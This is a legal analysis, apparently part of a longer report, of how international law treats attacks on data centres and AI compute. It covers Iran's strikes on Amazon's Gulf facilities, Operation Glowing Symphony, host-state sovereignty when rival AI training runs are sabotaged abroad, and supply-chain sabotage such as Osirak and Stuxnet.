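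Just Security addresses only targeting. It treats the Emirates and Bahrain as parties to an armed conflict with Iran from the moment Iran bombarded them. This does not mean they had joined the American campaign, because a state that is attacked is in an armed conflict whether or not it chose to be.

An attacker may aim only at military objectives, and everything else is a civilian object. The accepted definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law.

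Whether a data centre qualifies usually depends on its present use or its purpose, meaning its intended future use. Storing intelligence or running an AI system that helps to plan operations would plainly qualify, but storing personnel files for park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers would not.

A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough to make a data centre a lawful target, because the particular building has to serve the military. A data centre also does not qualify just because a model now in military use was trained there, since destroying the building would no longer affect the model. Even in wartime, a state that wanted to bomb a commercial training run would need to show that the armed forces were using the cluster or were going to.

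Amazon is one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, but Just Security found no public information showing that any military was using the buildings Iran hit. American rules generally require contractors to keep defence data inside the United States or on defence premises, unless an official authorises otherwise. Military use of the buildings for AI processing is somewhat more plausible than for storage, because forces in the Gulf might want computing power nearby to get faster responses.

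Iranian state television said the IRGC attacked the sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Taken literally, this comes close to admitting that the strikes were illegal, because an attacker must establish what a building does before striking it and, on the prevailing view, must treat it as civilian if in doubt. The broadcaster may have chosen its words badly, and Iran may have had intelligence it did not publish. If it had none, the strikes were unlawful for that reason alone, and the extent of the harm to other tenants would affect only the reparation Iran owed.

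### One military tenant among many civilians

Suppose a building holds a thousand servers. An air force rents fifty of them to sort drone footage during a war, and the other 950 serve a foreign bank, a hospital group and some start-ups. Lawyers generally accept that military use of part of a structure makes the whole of it targetable, so the fifty servers make the building a military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must still take harm to the civilian servers into account.

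They matter, if at all, under two other rules. The proportionality rule forbids an attack expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The precautions rule requires an attacker to do what is feasible to avoid or reduce that harm.

The United States and Israel hold that if a building cannot be attacked in part, all of it is a military objective. On this view, the 950 civilian servers do not count under either rule. A commander would have to consider technicians in the building, people nearby and neighbouring civilian buildings, but not the bank's machines.

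The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, holds that a commander must weigh harm to the civilian parts. The commander would compare the loss of 950 civilian servers with the advantage of disabling 50 military ones. If a cyber operation could cut off only the air force, or a smaller weapon could destroy only the air force's hall, the commander would have to use that method where feasible.

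The ICRC's view protects shared compute better, but pooling may weaken that protection. Just Security applies the view to servers the attacker could identify as dedicated solely to civilian use. In a pooled cloud, work moves from machine to machine, so few servers may be identifiable as purely civilian. A bank that rents its own locked hall is therefore in a better position than one that rents time on a shared pool.

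If the air force also keeps copies of its data in three other centres, destroying this one gains the attacker little, so less civilian damage would make the attack excessive. If the fifty servers are running an AI system that cannot run elsewhere, destroying them could give the attacker a considerable advantage.

On either view, most of what the tenants lose does not count, because the rules concern death, injury and physical damage. Losing access to a bank account is an inconvenience, which counts only if it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a system's loss of function is itself damage, or whether data is an object that an attack can damage. On both views, the deaths of patients because a hospital lost its records do count if the attacker could have foreseen them, but outsiders seldom know which services a particular data centre hosts.

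Opinio Juris takes a stricter position, arguing that a bomb cannot hit only the military servers in a shared data centre, so attacking one is likely to be indiscriminate, and that Iran's strikes were probably war crimes. This conclusion is reasonable for buildings with no military use, but it goes too far for the building with fifty air-force servers, because that attack would be aimed at a specific military objective. Its lawfulness would depend on whether the civilian harm was excessive, and according to Just Security, there is too little public information to judge this for the Amazon sites.

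The targeting rules in the law of armed conflict apply regardless of nationality. They protect the foreign bank's servers to the same extent as a local bank's, because the servers are civilian. If a strike satisfies those rules, the bank's home government cannot object under them that its companies were neutral.

Militaries can reduce the problem by keeping their computing separate from civilian services, and they have some duty to try. Parties to a conflict must take feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under their control from the effects of attacks. South Korea keeps its defence data in a dedicated centre, so a North Korean cyberattack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modular data centres. But the duty covers only what is practicable, and a military that wants the most advanced chips may say that only the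 commercial clouds have them.

### What self-defence excuses towards the host states

Under Article 21 of the ILC Articles, an act is not wrongful if it is a lawful measure of self-defence taken in conformity with the UN Charter. If the American and Israeli attack of 28 February was unlawful, as Iran maintains, Iran could use necessary and proportionate force against those two states. But the Emirates and Bahrain are separate states, and a drone that explodes in Dubai is a use of force against the Emirates even if it was meant to hurt the Pentagon.

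The International Law Commission's commentary offers Iran little support, because the Commission left open what Article 21 excuses towards third states. It accepted only that there may be effects on them "in certain circumstances", and cited the International Court of Justice on how neutrality law continues to apply. It was clearer that self-defence never excuses a breach of the basic rules on the conduct of hostilities. If the Amazon buildings were civilian, Article 21 would not excuse attacking them, even in a case brought by the United States.

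Iran has tried to avoid the problem by denying that the Gulf states were bystanders. Baghaei relied on General Assembly Resolution 3314, the UN's 1974 definition of aggression, under which a state commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory for an act of aggression against a third. If the Emirates did this, Iran could argue that it was defending itself against the Emirates too. The argument has a reasonable legal basis, but it depends on facts that the host states deny. According to News Made Clear, Bahrain told the Security Council in April that the Gulf states were not parties to the war and that nobody had attacked Iran from their bases.

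Even if American aircraft did fly from Gulf bases, Iran would still have to explain why it needed to hit a data centre. In 2003, in a case brought by Iran, the International Court of Justice considered American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s. The United States pleaded self-defence, saying Iran had used the platforms to support attacks on shipping. The court was not convinced by the evidence of military activity there, or that attacking the platforms had been necessary, and it rejected the plea. Under the standard Iran invoked in that case, it would have to produce evidence about each Amazon building.

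Iran has a narrower argument under neutrality law. A neutral state must not let one side conduct military operations from its territory. If it fails to prevent this, many governments accept that the other side may act against the enemy forces there. Just Security recognises that strikes on American bases in the Gulf might raise this question, but the data centres were not American military facilities. Iran's argument is strongest for the damage in Bahrain on 1 March, if the drone was aimed at a lawful military target nearby. The Commission left open whether self-defence excuses incidental damage on a third state's soil.

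The Security Council effectively treated Iran's attacks on the host states as unlawful. It affirmed a right of self-defence in response to Iran's "armed attacks" on its neighbours, who would have had no such right if Iran had been acting in lawful self-defence. The Council is a political body, and it was judging the whole campaign. It made its finding before the April and July strikes and did not examine the data centres individually. The finding still strongly supports a claim by the Emirates or Bahrain.

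Iran's changing explanations also weaken its plea of self-defence. Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the IRGC described the 1 April strike as retaliation for the "assassinations" of Iranians. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reports that in July the IRGC said it was answering an American strike on a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin, though it also cited Amazon's work for American military intelligence. Self-defence must be necessary to stop or repel an attack, so retaliation does not qualify. In November Baghaei said Iran had targeted only American military bases and assets used to launch attacks. A commercial data centre would fit that description only if selling cloud services to the Pentagon made all of a company's property military, which it does not under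 the targeting rules.

The tenants' home governments have a harder case than the host states. Iran used no force on their territory, so its clearest breach was of an obligation it did not owe to them individually. Investment treaties usually require a state to protect only investments in its own territory, so a treaty between Iran and a tenant's home country would seldom cover servers in Dubai.

### What the customers could claim from Amazon

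Amazon's standard contract terms give customers very little after a drone strike. Under the service-level agreement for its rented servers, as it stood before the war, Amazon aims for 99.99% monthly uptime across a region. If it falls short, customers can request a credit against future bills worth 10% of the month's charge for the affected service, rising to 30% if uptime falls below 99% and 100% if it falls below 95%. A bank paying $20,000 a month for its servers could therefore receive at most $20,000 in credit for a month without them, however much business it lost.

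It was probably not entitled to even that, because the agreement excludes outages from causes beyond Amazon's reasonable control. The general customer agreement also has a force majeure clause, which releases a party from liability when an outside event prevents performance, and the clause lists war. Other terms make customers responsible for their own backups and cap Amazon's liability at roughly what the customer paid for the service over the previous year. Amazon can still waive charges to keep customers, and large customers often negotiate better terms.

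Abuwasel, who practises law in the Emirates, thinks local courts might be less willing to excuse a provider. He relies on a dispute that went through three levels of the Dubai courts, ending in 2017. A charter company had cancelled a flight because Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. The courts held that the company had promised a result, not just reasonable effort, and that disruption was foreseeable because the parties had signed the contract during a regional war. The contract dissolved and the company bore the loss. On this reasoning, Amazon would have to refund its customers unless the contract clearly put the risk of military disruption on them.

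The comparison is weaker for the March strikes than for the later ones. Most of Amazon's tenants signed up before 28 February, when there was no war between Iran and the Emirates to foresee. A company that signed in May would have a better argument. The customer would also need to get the case before a Gulf court applying Gulf law, and Amazon's standard agreement often specifies another country's law. Even a customer that won completely on this reasoning would get back only its fees, with no compensation for losses such as a bank's transactions or a start-up's data. Insurance may not cover those losses either, since many policies exclude war.

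### Whether they had a claim against Iran

Abuwasel thinks private claims against Iran are very unlikely to succeed, and cites a 1923 arbitration. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the US Navy cut undersea telegraph cables belonging to a British company, the Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company, to disrupt Spanish military messages. Britain claimed compensation on the company's behalf, but the tribunal refused, holding that a legitimate act of war created no duty to pay for the property. The company's concession from Spain had required it to carry official messages, which tied its cables closely to the Spanish war effort.

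The precedent helps Iran only if the strikes were legitimate acts of war. It does not apply if the data centres were civilian or Iran had no right to use force in the Emirates. The case also concerned the company that owned the cables, whose position was like Amazon's, and included no claim for customers whose telegrams never arrived.

Most tenants are closer to the merchant. They had a contractual right to service from Amazon, but against Iran they had only an interest in Amazon's machines continuing to work. A firm with its own servers in a rented hall would have a stronger claim, because Iran would have destroyed its property. Either would normally need a government to take up its claim, since national courts generally grant foreign states immunity for wartime acts.

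Foreign companies have recovered war losses from a state before, through a special UN scheme. In Resolution 687 (1991), the Security Council held Iraq liable for any direct loss to foreign governments, nationals and corporations resulting from its invasion of Kuwait. A UN commission examined the claims and paid out about $52 billion over three decades, mostly from Iraqi oil revenue. Claimants did not have to prove that individual attacks had violated the targeting rules, because Iraq's liability was based on the invasion itself. A similar scheme could cover Amazon's cloud customers if their losses counted as direct, but it would require a new Security Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto.

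## A cyber operation on servers in third countries: Glowing Symphony (2016)

Iran's drones clearly exploded on Emirati territory. A remote operation can stop the same kind of server without anyone crossing a border, and governments disagree about whether the host state then has a legal complaint.

The United States faced this problem in 2016, when it broke into accounts that Islamic State used to publish propaganda from commercial servers around the world. *Operation Glowing Symphony (2016)*, an entry in a database that NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE) helps to maintain, describes this as the first offensive cyber operation that the United States confirmed.

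### What Cyber Command did

The fullest account is a Washington Post report, *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (Nakashima, 2017), based on interviews with about a dozen current and former officials. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber arm, obtained the passwords to several ISIS administrator accounts and changed them, locking out the group's media staff. It then deleted battlefield videos and other material.

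The Pentagon had drawn up a list of about 35 countries, outside the war zones of Iraq and Syria, where hosting companies might hold such material. The US government notified about 15 of them and acted in five or six. The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies* implies that the five or six were among the 15, but Nakashima's wording is ambiguous. This matters legally because a state that never heard about the operation cannot have agreed to it. The government wrote a notification plan, dated 4 November 2016, but Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, found almost all of it blacked out except Israeli and Dutch contact points at the foot of each page.

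The military authorised the operation four days later, and it was still running in July 2017. Cyber Command called it a success. But about a month in, American intelligence officers concluded that the effect was short-lived at best, because Islamic State had restored the material or moved it to new servers. An AI developer with backups could do the same, and an acting state that pursued it would need to break into servers in more countries.

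### The argument over telling allies

The heads of the CIA, the State Department, the FBI and national intelligence wanted to notify the host states, especially allies. Officials at these agencies worried that secret operations inside other countries would damage cooperation on law enforcement, intelligence and counterterrorism. Germany was the most sensitive case, because Edward Snowden's disclosures had shown a few years earlier that the United States was intercepting Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone calls. A former official asked Nakashima to imagine the American reaction if an ally ran an operation that affected servers in the United States "without giving us a heads-up".

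Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and his senior commanders replied that the Pentagon already had authority to counter terrorists' use of the internet without giving notice. The Pentagon also insisted that the operation would have no harmful collateral effects. Its leaders feared that a warning would leak, which could alert Islamic State and reveal Cyber Command's capabilities to other adversaries.

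As Nakashima reports it, this argument was about American authority and diplomacy, and little of it concerned international law. An American authorisation could settle whether Carter needed anyone's permission in Washington, but not what the United States owed Germany. The main reason for giving notice was to keep allies' goodwill. The 15 notifications are therefore weak evidence that international law requires notice, since a practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe they are legally obliged to. Nakashima also mentions no protest from a host state, but some hosts may not have known about the operation.

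Some of the delay had other causes. Volz (2020), in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*, reported from declassified files that at least one agency formally refused to concur, disputing either the scope of the operation or the need for it. One former official said the debate was partly about whether to collect intelligence from the accounts or destroy them. Marks, in *Here's the inside story of Cyber Command's campaign to hack ISIS*, also found that agencies were worried about losing intelligence.

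Frustration with the process helped persuade the Trump administration to adopt new rules in 2018 that require less consultation between agencies. The officials most likely to speak up for a host state may therefore have less chance to do so in future operations.

### How far the comparison goes

The operation targeted Islamic State, an armed group, so the United States could not justify it as a countermeasure, which is available only against a state that has broken international law. The United States had justified its air strikes in Syria as self-defence, but that argument does not obviously extend to a hosting company in Germany. The United States would have had to argue that it owed Germany no relevant duty, that Germany had agreed, or that some other excuse applied.

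A state that sabotages a rival's AI project may be able to justify the sabotage as a countermeasure against that rival. But a countermeasure does not excuse a breach of obligations owed to other states, so the saboteur's legal position towards an innocent host state is no better than the United States' position was towards Germany.

The acts were also narrower than most of the sabotage envisaged under MAIM. Cyber Command mainly targeted accounts, and deleting one customer's videos need not affect anyone else on the machine. However, the operation also took down servers and websites, according to CCDCOE's entry. The closest AI equivalent would be to delete one developer's model and leave the rest of the data centre running. If even that wrongs the host state, shutting down a whole data hall certainly does.

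### Three views of what the host is owed

Kurosaki found that governments fall into roughly three groups on sovereignty in cyberspace. Their statements also give some idea of what they would say about a state whose people only lose a service.

The African Union takes the strictest view. It holds that unauthorised access is unlawful however little harm it does (CCDCOE, *Common position of the African Union (2024)*). It adds that an operation in one country that causes a loss of functionality in a third "may" breach the third state's sovereignty too.

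France's position is close to this. Under CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, any state cyberattack on French systems, or any effect a state produces on French territory by digital means, is a breach. Copying a file would be enough, because "cyberattack" here covers any operation that compromises a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, as Opinio Juris' *France’s Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) explains.

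Most NATO governments look at a cyber operation's effects to judge whether it violates sovereignty. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a study by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, which found that 27 of the 32 allies had stated a position by early 2026, either individually or through a joint EU declaration. Most treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can break. They would probably find a breach if an operation caused substantial harm on another state's territory, and no breach if the effects were negligible. Between these extremes, they would weigh the operation's scope, scale, impact and severity.

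The UK government accepted sovereignty as a general principle in *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021), but said the principle alone does not prohibit any cyber operation that the rule against intervention would allow. It later restated this position, according to CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2022)*.

The best argument for the strict view is that sovereignty has always included a right to keep other states out. A military aircraft that enters foreign airspace without permission breaks the law even if it damages nothing. The African Union also argues that a harm threshold would in practice benefit the few states with the most advanced cyber forces. But the strict view makes ordinary electronic espionage unlawful, although many governments practise it and few admit to owing reparation for it. Britain argues that a prohibition needs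 a clear basis in custom or treaty. This is a fair demand, but as more governments declare that the rule exists, it is becoming harder to say that it has no such basis.

For example, suppose the campus from the opening example is in a third state. The acting state breaks into the operator's management software and shuts down one hall for two days. There is no fire and nobody dies. But the foreign bank's payment system was in that hall, so 400,000 people in the bank's home country cannot use their cards for those two days.

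| View of sovereignty | Host state | Bank's home state |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a breach | Breach as soon as the acting state gets in | Breach on France's wording, if failed payments count as an effect on its territory; possible breach for the African Union |
| Only certain effects are a breach | Probably a breach, because a whole hall stopped working | Uncertain; depends on how serious the payment failures were |
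| No separate rule | No breach, unless the acting state was coercing the host | No breach, unless the acting state was coercing the home state |

If the acting state had deleted only the AI developer's files, the bank's home state would have no claim on any view. The host state would have a claim on the strict view, but its claim would be doubtful on the effects view, since the machines would still work and only one tenant would have lost anything. Most of the host states in Glowing Symphony were probably in this position, although a server that went down would strengthen the host state's claim.

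Britain's view is less permissive than the table suggests. Its statement says that operations that undermine another state's financial stability or target its essential medical services could be unlawful interventions. But the bank's home state would still struggle to show coercion if its people lost their payments only as a side effect of the operation.

Because of these differences, no single answer fits every pair of states, but the host's position is reasonably clear. *Mapping the Position* counts 27 states that have individually set out a view on sovereignty in cyberspace and 55 that have done so jointly through the African Union. Few of them share Britain's view. A state that remotely disables a shared hall in a third country has probably breached a duty to the host, unless the host agreed. The claim of the bank's home state is much less certain. It would be stronger if the outage disrupted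 hospitals or a national payment network, and very weak if it only took some company websites offline.

### Rival developers on other countries' machines

The question has become more pressing because Chinese developers now do a good deal of their training outside China. *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a Financial Times finding that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained leading models on clusters they lease from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia. 华尔街见闻 reports that contracted data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300.

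These arrangements extend beyond South-East Asia. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Moonshot was looking for chips in Europe. A state trying to slow Chinese AI might therefore find its targets in Japan or the European Union.

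Not all of these clusters would be worth attacking. Tan estimates that the chips INF Tech uses in Indonesia are enough to adjust a frontier model, but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The evidence about who uses a cluster can also be weak. Kratsios, at the White House, said only that Moonshot had "likely" trained on the chips in Thailand, and Nvidia's then chief executive disagreed with the accusation (Stan 2026, *White House*). If the acting state is wrong about who is using a cluster, it will harm the host and the other tenants without affecting its intended target.

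Until 19 November 2026, the rentals were mostly legal under American law, which controlled where the chips went but not who used them remotely. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

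The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 750 of them would reach it. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the buyer is American-owned.

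Chinese companies had expected restrictions and were already hurrying to rent capacity abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Within days of the announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, The Information reported in *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

The cancelled deal makes sabotage harder to justify. A plea of necessity requires that sabotage was the only way, which is hard to argue if an export rule can end a Chinese developer's access without touching a server. A state that carried out the sabotage might answer that export rules work slowly and do little about a training run that is nearly finished. That answer is strongest for clusters already in place, but the United States would still need to explain why it could not persuade the host or the operator to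 stop the run.

### Why the host's position matters more when the compute is abroad

When a Chinese company trains its models in Malaysia, sabotage of the cluster takes place on Malaysian territory. China is still the target state, but it cannot say that anyone entered its own systems. It may also feel few effects at home, because developers that run their finished models in China could keep those services going. China would probably have to rely on the rule against intervention. Its July 2026 position paper may help, because it states that every country has the right to choose its own path for developing AI (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance*, 2026). But Corn and Jensen's argument that slowing a research project is not necessarily coercion would also apply here.

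The host state can therefore have a better claim than the state whose AI programme the sabotage was meant to slow. This also makes the plea of countermeasures much less useful. Even if China has broken the law first, the plea does not cover the clearest breach, which is of a duty owed to Malaysia.

Host states may well press such claims. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that Thailand affirmed in July 2025 that sovereignty applies in full to what states do in cyberspace. Thailand would presumably object if a foreign state disabled a cluster there. If the operation was meant to punish a breach of American chip rules, Thailand could also object that the United States appeared to be enforcing its own law on Thai soil. The African Union considers such enforcement unlawful even when it does no harm.

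The simplest way for the acting state to avoid the problem is to ask the host state for consent, which must come from someone with authority to speak for that state. Notifying a government is not enough. If Germany received a warning in 2016 and did not reply, its silence would be poor evidence that it agreed. A cloud operator's help is not enough either, because a company cannot give up its government's rights.

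The terms of the consent matter most on shared machines. If Malaysia allowed a foreign agency to delete one developer's training run, that consent would not cover a power cut that takes a hospital offline.

A willing host could also stop the training run itself, using its own law and officials. It could order the operator to suspend one customer and give the others time to move. No foreign state would then have to interfere with servers in Malaysia, and other tenants would probably lose little. The developer might have a claim in the Malaysian courts or under an investment treaty, so the legal risk would move to the host. Hosts will often refuse because of that risk and because they want the business. Asking the host also means telling people who may warn the developer, and Carter's side raised the same concern about Islamic State.

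### When the host itself becomes responsible

If the host refuses, the acting state needs a separate excuse towards it. The acting state could plead necessity, though this is difficult to establish against an innocent state. It could also argue that the host is not innocent because it has knowingly let others use its territory to harm the acting state.

In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, brought after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice stated that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Lawyers call this duty due diligence. In the African Union's view, a state must take feasible measures within its means but need not guarantee success. The duty arises only when the state knows, or should know, of a wrongful act, and controlling the territory where a server stands does not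 prove such knowledge.

France regards due diligence as a binding customary duty that applies online. It accepts that a failure to meet this duty may justify countermeasures but not, by itself, the use of force. According to ComplexDiscovery, most NATO allies also consider the duty binding, while Britain and the United States think it has not yet become law in cyberspace. On the British and American view, the acting state therefore has no basis for a countermeasure against a host that merely failed to act, although Britain also gives the host very little protection against remote interference.

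Even where the duty exists, renting chips to a foreign AI developer does not breach it. A host state breaches the duty only if it tolerates something that violates another state's rights. Without a treaty on the matter, neither training a powerful model nor evading American export rules normally violates those rights.

The case would be different if the tenant used the cluster to attack somebody. Suppose the target state's intelligence service rents part of the campus and uses an AI system there to break into the acting state's power grid. The acting state sends the host the technical evidence and asks it to suspend the account. The host could do so but refuses because the tenant is a valuable customer. On the French view, the host has broken its own obligation, and the acting state may take proportionate countermeasures to make it comply. Suspending the account remotely might qualify, but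 destroying the campus would not, because it would go far beyond what was needed to stop the intrusion.

If the host had looked into the complaint and could not identify the account, it would probably have met its duty. In most such cases, the main dispute will be over what the host knew, because governments seldom know what customers are doing in a commercial data centre. That may change, as Malaysia is considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of high-end chips, according to 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. Such a law would make it easier for Malaysia to stop a dangerous use without foreign sabotage, but it would also weaken any claim that Malaysia did not know about the use.

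Even a valid countermeasure against a negligent host would leave the bank's home government with any claim it had over the lost payments.

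## Sabotage through suppliers: Iraq's reactor parts, Siemens controllers and Nvidia chips

A state can also slow a rival's AI programme by interfering with the companies that supply it, before any machine reaches a data centre. Many of these companies are in third states. The claims their governments can make depend mostly on where the sabotage takes place and whether the supplier loses property or only business. AI chips are a fairly new target, but nuclear programmes have long relied on a few foreign suppliers, and saboteurs have used those suppliers before.

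### Reactor parts in a French workshop

In November 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a research reactor, later known as Osirak, in a deal that also secured Iraqi oil for France at a stable price. A company at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, built the reactor vessels. They were almost ready to ship when explosions damaged them in the early hours of 6 April 1979. *Silences et tabous*, a collection of local history (Gomez-Estienne, Viollet-Repetto and colleagues, 2020), reports that five men had got into the building easily.

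Several environmental groups claimed responsibility, but according to The Press' *‘Foreign agents’ blew up N-gear* (1979), the police did not take them seriously and the town's mayor blamed foreign agents. Suspicion soon fell on Israel, which feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb. Christian Science Monitor's *Iraqi-French nuclear deal worries Israel* reported in 1980 that intelligence circles in Paris generally blamed the Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, and that Israel had never publicly accepted responsibility. Some later accounts, including one from the University of Southern California's Dornsife college, state Israel's role as fact. They are probably right, but France could not easily have used a shared belief among intelligence officers as evidence in court.

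France went ahead with the sale. Iraq wanted new vessels as soon as possible, and in September the French prime minister, Raymond Barre, promised repairs with a seven-year guarantee. The company delivered the vessels in October. That date fits the six-month delay reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*, but not the two years given in Time's *Attack*.

The company's director told staff representatives that insurance would cover the repairs, which would cost 30 million francs. France does not appear to have made any public claim against Israel, so the insurers probably bore most of the loss.

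As well as the Iraqi order, the explosions damaged equipment for nuclear installations in Belgium and West Germany, according to The Press. The workshop was building for several unrelated customers, much as a shared data centre serves unrelated tenants.

### What France could have claimed

If Israel was responsible, its agents entered France and set off explosives there, which breached French sovereignty on any view and may also have been an unlawful use of force. Israel could not excuse this as a countermeasure against Iraq, because it breached obligations it owed to France.

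Israel could have tried to argue that France was a wrongdoer too. In July 1980 its foreign minister, Yitzhak Shamir, told the French ambassador that Israel held France "exclusively responsible" for whatever came of the reactor, as Ford records in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*. But a countermeasure must respond to an earlier breach, and it is hard to find one by France. France had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Iraq had joined and had accepted international inspections of the reactor. Selling a dangerous reactor to a government hostile to Israel may have been reckless without breaching any duty France owed Israel.

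Iraq's claim would have been weaker than France's because nothing happened on Iraqi territory. Iraq lost property if it already owned the vessels, but mainly time if the company still owned them. Belgium and West Germany were in a similar position, with even less reason to think anyone had acted against them.

France behaved differently two years later, when Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. France asked the UN Security Council to condemn the attack and demanded that Israel pay reparations, according to Eytan's *Head of French Atomic Agency Says Iraq Could Not Have Used Reactor*. The Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487, considered Iraq entitled to redress, and noted that Israel had acknowledged responsibility.

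France therefore demanded more in public over the raid on a reactor in Iraq than it had over a bombing at home. One possible explanation is that Israel acknowledged the raid, so France did not have to prove who was responsible. France also had a new president by then, and the raid had killed a French citizen.

France itself was the saboteur in the clearest case of a government compensating another state for sabotage on that state's territory. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. New Zealand caught two of the agents, and France admitted its role. In 1986 the UN secretary-general, whom both governments had asked to settle the dispute, ruled that France must apologise and pay New Zealand $7 million. If the agents had got away, New Zealand might have had a strong legal claim but nobody to bring it against, as France did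 in 1979.

### Siemens and the Stuxnet worm

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, was designed to act on industrial control systems made by a German supplier, Siemens. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created it, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

Siemens learned of the Stuxnet worm on 14 July 2010 and gave its customers a removal tool eight days later, according to Control Global's *Siemens Updates News on Stuxnet Virus* (2010). By late August it had received 15 reports of infected plants, about a third of them in Germany. Automation World's *Siemens Provides Stuxnet Update* carried the company's statement that it knew of no case in which the worm had affected production or made a plant fail. The affected customers included chemical plants and power stations, and those outside Germany were in the United States, Asia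 and other parts of Western Europe, according to The Local's *Cyber worm found at German industrial plants*.

The worm infected many more computers than industrial plants. DW's *Cyber worm* lists infections in Indonesia, India, the United States, Australia, Britain, Malaysia and Pakistan. The security company Symantec estimated in August 2010 that 60% of the infected computers were in Iran, which would put 40% in other countries.

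Even where the worm did no damage, plant owners had work to do. *ICS Advisory*, from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, warned them that the removal tool might leave altered files behind and that an infection could involve many changes to a system. An engineer at a German chemical works could therefore have spent days checking controllers that had never malfunctioned. Siemens had to distribute the tool and support these customers. Iran also criticized the company. International Business Times' *Iran Blasts Siemens For Role In Stuxnet Worm* reported that an Iranian official named Jalali blamed Siemens for its part in the affair and wanted the attacking countries held legally responsible.

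No third state appears to have made a public claim over Stuxnet. The likely reasons are that the known damage outside Iran was small, many of the affected countries were allies of the suspected states, and no government had admitted responsibility. Some of the affected countries also run cyber operations and may not have wanted a strict rule. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they thought the worm lawful.

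Under the strict view of sovereignty in cyberspace, every country with infected systems had a claim, regardless of the effects. The effects view requires more serious harm than a few days spent checking systems, which would probably not qualify.

### When a state alters a product without telling its maker

Germany's position as the home of Siemens is harder to assess, because it is debatable whether the maker of a sabotaged product is like the bankrupt company in the International Law Commission's example, which had an interest but no right.

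Siemens's loss was arguably incidental. The controllers were in Iran and no longer belonged to the company. If a state blows up its enemy's German-made trucks, Germany has no claim merely because they were made there, and the same should hold for controllers. Siemens may sell less afterwards, but international law gives it no general right to its customers' confidence, and any lost sales also depend on those customers' decisions.

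Someone who secretly alters a product relies on buyers' trust in its maker, so the loss of trust is closely tied to the method. Blowing up a truck, by contrast, does not make the maker's other customers doubt their own trucks. The loss of trust is therefore quite different from the indirect, unintentional harm that the *Cysne* arbitrators described. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended that states take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of supply chains and try to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions. The General Assembly called on states to be guided by the group's report. The recommendation is voluntary, so Germany could not base a claim on it, but it suggests that governments see tampering with products as a problem in its own right.

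Under current law, the first argument is stronger when the alteration happens inside the target state after delivery and stays there. The second becomes more persuasive the closer to the maker the alteration happens, or the more it spreads to other buyers, but in those cases the maker's government often has a more ordinary claim based on territory.

Suppose a company in a third state makes the cooling controls for the data-centre campus, and the acting state alters them so that the AI developer's hall overheats.

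| Where the alteration happens | Claim of the maker's home state | Claims of other customers' home states |
|---|---|---|
| At the maker's factory, by agents in person | Clear, because they acted on its territory without consent | None unless altered controls reach them |
| On the maker's computers, from abroad | Depends on its view of sovereignty; stronger if production stops | None unless altered controls reach them |
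| At the campus, after delivery | Doubtful; the maker has probably lost only business | None if the effects stay in one hall |
| In every copy the maker sells | Depends on whether the acting state reached the maker's own territory or systems | Good where equipment fails; doubtful where owners only have to check it |

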